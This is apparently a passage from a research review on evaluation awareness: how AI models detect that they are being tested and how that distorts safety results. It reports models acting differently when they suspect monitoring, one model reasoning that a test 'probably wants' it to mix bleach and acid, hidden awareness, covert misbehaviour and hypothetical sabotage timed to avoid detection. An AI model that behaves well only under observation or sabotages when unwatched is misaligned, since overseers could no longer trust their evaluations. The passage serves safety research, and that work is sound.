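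Researchers therefore also search models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the two groups of alignment tests that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how its work would be monitored or graded much more often, in 62% and 76% of cases in those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. Another AI model read the reasoning and judged that these thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments. That judgment relies on the written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the decisions.

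A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but considered it likely that they were sometimes aware of it and did not say so.

The number of remarks about being tested also depends on how much of a model's reasoning researchers can read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, looked for such remarks from GPT-5 and found none, but Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that it had no access to the model's reasoning. This is detection bias, because researchers can examine models more closely when the models show their reasoning. Asking every model the same question about the same transcripts would equalize the monitoring, as scheduled examinations did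 in the PEPI trial, but it would measure only the ability to recognize a test.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models comply with requests at different rates depending on whether they suspect a test of their abilities or of their safety. The overall share of replies that mention testing can therefore change while the share relevant to safety stays the same.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness and its effects across their models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically clear correlation. Models that were better at spotting test transcripts changed their behaviour less when the researchers reworded harmful requests (a rank correlation of −0.79). We would not expect this if better recognition generally made models adapt their behaviour to tests. However, an unmeasured difference in how companies trained the models could explain both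 the better recognition and the smaller change in behaviour.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

Researchers can test whether recognition changes behaviour by giving a model the same request with and without a cue that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests when nothing was added and 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response.

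Compliance fell when the prompt said that the situation was a test, and fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that it was real. The first drop looks like a model behaving better for a test, but if models were careful only in tests, the second message should have made them less careful. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes a model more cautious, or perhaps a prompt that stresses that the situation is real looks like a test.

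The comparison also lacks a condition that clearly represents ordinary use. The requests came from a public benchmark, so models may have recognized them as tests even without the added wording. That wording changed what the researchers told the models, but it may not have changed what the models recognized.

Most of the effects on individual models were too small to distinguish from chance. Across four alternative wordings and 35 models, an AI grader found a statistically significant change in 21 of 140 comparisons, while a method based on keywords found one.

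In a separate experiment, the researchers gave one small model 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the situation was described as real or hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. But it complied about equally often (11.2% and 11.4%), and it gave ambiguous answers more often to the hypothetical requests. Its reasoning contained signs of evaluation awareness about twice as often in the hypothetical versions, where it refused less.

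Experiments by Nayan and colleagues show that wording can change a model's behaviour substantially. In one model, describing a situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points. They argue that benchmarks make models look safer than they are in ordinary use, but their results don't show that models are generally safer when they recognize a test.

### DeepSeek and the simulated robot

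In *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a robot study, one model acted unsafely less often when it mentioned that it might be in a test. Alt created 11 tasks in which an innocent instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. For example, an operator asks for a laboratory solution mixed from two bottles, which the records show contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Six models attempted each task in six settings, ranging from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

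Early versions of the tasks presented the hazard immediately, and models often suspected a test. Alt therefore put one or two harmless jobs before each hazardous one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly available model, still mentioned a possible test in 255 of its 660 hazardous episodes. It acted unsafely in 24% of those 255 episodes and in 39% of the other 405. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, showed smaller differences in the same direction.

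DeepSeek's rate of unsafe acts was 15 percentage points lower when it suspected a test, but this does not show that suspicion caused the difference. Suspicion was not assigned at random, and it was most common in settings where DeepSeek was already safe.

| Setting | Episodes with stated suspicion | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imaginary robot | 61% | 2% |
| Chat as the robot | 43% | 1% |
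| Image of the scene | 33% | 21% |
| Complete plan of robot commands | 57% | 49% |
| Step-by-step control, text only | 9% | 48% |
| Step-by-step control, simulated arm | 29% | 80% |

If suspicion had no effect within any setting, each of the 255 episodes with suspicion and the 405 without it would be as likely to be unsafe as any other episode in its setting. The expected unsafe rates would then be 28% with suspicion and 37% without it. The mix of settings alone therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the observed gap.

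The danger in the scene could explain some of the rest. A model that notices bleach next to acid may refuse because the mixture is dangerous and also suspect a test because the scene looks contrived. Noticing the hazard would then be a confounder. Two of the settings provide some evidence for this. When DeepSeek planned a complete series of commands, it suspected a test in 57% of hazardous episodes but only 22% of episodes with a harmless version of the same task. When it worked from an image, the figures were 33% and 15%. In the chat about an imaginary robot, however, the harmless tasks prompted more suspicion (80% versus 61%), so danger is not the only thing that raises suspicion.

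Refusal may also lead to suspicion, rather than suspicion leading to refusal. In the hazardous tasks, when a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times. DeepSeek then had more chances to reason about why the operator was insisting. If the labels covered this later reasoning, an episode that began with a refusal was more likely to be labeled suspicious.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave more safely. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and mixed bleach with acid. Alt says that simulations will underestimate unsafe behaviour in real use if the overall pattern holds more generally, but adds that awareness did not seem to affect outcomes systematically.

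Researchers can't solve the problem by discarding episodes in which a model mentions a test. For DeepSeek, this would raise the measured rate of unsafe acts from 33% to 39%. But it would remove 61% of the episodes in the first chat setting and only 9% of those with text-only control, so much of the increase would come from the changed mix of settings.

Discarding such episodes can still be a useful check. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared models' reasoning when a preference cue came from the user and when it came from a software tool. On 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of runs in any condition showed signs of evaluation awareness. The difference between the two kinds of cue remained when those runs were excluded, so awareness probably does not explain it, although the paper notes that excluding runs could itself introduce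 selection effects.

### Changing awareness directly

Experiments provide better evidence when they change a model's awareness of being tested and keep the task the same. Researchers have added remarks about testing to a model's reasoning, removed them, or altered the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, but the results conflict.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark, but Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of openly available reasoning models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal awareness and found effects that varied in size and direction.

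Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small Llama model and gave it 200 harmful requests. Moving the activity towards "test" raised the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and moving it towards "ordinary use" lowered the share by about the same amount. This is the opposite of what safety researchers usually worry about, which is that models behave more safely when they recognize a test. Random alterations did not have these effects, so the direction of the change mattered. But the direction associated with testing may also represent other properties of a prompt, such as its formality.

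The experiments may conflict partly because they change different things. Removing a model's remark about testing does not remove the recognition behind it, so the model may behave the same way with or without the remark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes a study in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then got better scores on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. Finding no effect from stated awareness therefore doesn't rule out an effect from unstated recognition.

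To check their methods, some researchers have deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds certain notes to the code it writes only when it classifies a situation as a test. Shifting its internal activity towards its pattern in ordinary use made it add the notes less often. This shows the technique can work when researchers know what the model does in tests, but a habit trained on purpose may be easier to change than one that arose by accident.

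To learn whether safety training works outside tests, researchers need to compare models before and after training, both when the models recognize a test and when they do not, as in the invented table at the start of this section. Showing that awareness clearly affects behaviour is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being in a test reduced covert misbehaviour, so the apparent gains from safety training may partly reflect awareness.

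Training could produce such a gain without making the model any safer in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model acts unsafely 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not, and that training changes neither rate. Training only makes the model better at spotting tests, so that it suspects 80% of them instead of 20%. The rate of unsafe acts in tests then falls from 17% to 8%. If the model still suspects a test in 5% of ordinary conversations, the rate there stays at about 19%.

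### When real work would raise the same suspicion

A recognizable test can still give the right answer if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use. Souly and colleagues make this argument by separating suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a simulated tool, from suspicion caused by the task itself, such as a request to change how an AI company monitors its own models.

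Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of attempts at a sensitive task make a model suspicious, whether the task is real or part of a test. The model acts unsafely in 1% of attempts when it is suspicious and 10% when it is not. A realistic test would then measure the correct overall rate of unsafe behaviour, 4.6%. A test so crude that the model is always suspicious would measure only 1%. In a selection diagram, the crude environment would add an arrow from S to suspicion, which affects behaviour. A realistic environment removes that arrow but keeps the task's own influence on suspicion.

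The institute tried to build such an environment to test whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. It extended Petri, the testing tool described in the benchmark section, to imitate the coding agent Claude Code. It tested four models from 2025, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

To find out whether the environment revealed that it was a test, the researchers collected real Claude Code sessions from the institute's own staff and ran summaries of the same tasks in the simulation. They gave models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be from a test. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

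The models could still distinguish the sabotage tests from the staff's real sessions, often because the tasks were more sensitive and the stakes were higher. When they could reason before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test or trick in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%. The researchers had therefore removed much of the suspicion caused by the environment, but the tasks themselves still made the models suspicious.

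Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and judged every case in the sample to be a false alarm. The result is reassuring about the situations the institute tested, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation awareness still complicates it.

Petri's testing method also creates a selection problem. The AI model conducting the test can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or mentions a test. Looking only at the final version of each conversation would make both behaviors seem rarer than they were. Souly and colleagues therefore also reported how often each behavior occurred in any version of a conversation, and its average rate across all versions.

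Their argument about tasks depends on how similar testing and real use are, and the evidence on this is incomplete. The real sessions came from ordinary coding, and the researchers say that models probably do not yet do many of the high-stakes tasks they worry about. So nobody knows how often those tasks would make a model suspect a test in real use. That frequency might also change as such work becomes routine. If suspicion in the invented example fell from 60% to 10% of real attempts, the rate of unsafe acts would rise from 4.6% to 9.1% without any change in the model.

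Deployment simulation has the opposite limitation, because ordinary conversations contain few opportunities for serious sabotage. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's rates of evaluation awareness in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real ones on all three measures. Researchers can observe unsuspecting models doing everyday work, but most of their evidence about high-stakes work comes from models that suspect a test.

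A model might also sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. Souly and colleagues say their tests could miss this behavior. Matching the average level of suspicion between testing and real use would not be enough to rule it out. Even if 60% of attempts aroused suspicion in both, real work might occasionally offer an opportunity for sabotage that looked completely safe, while the tests never did.
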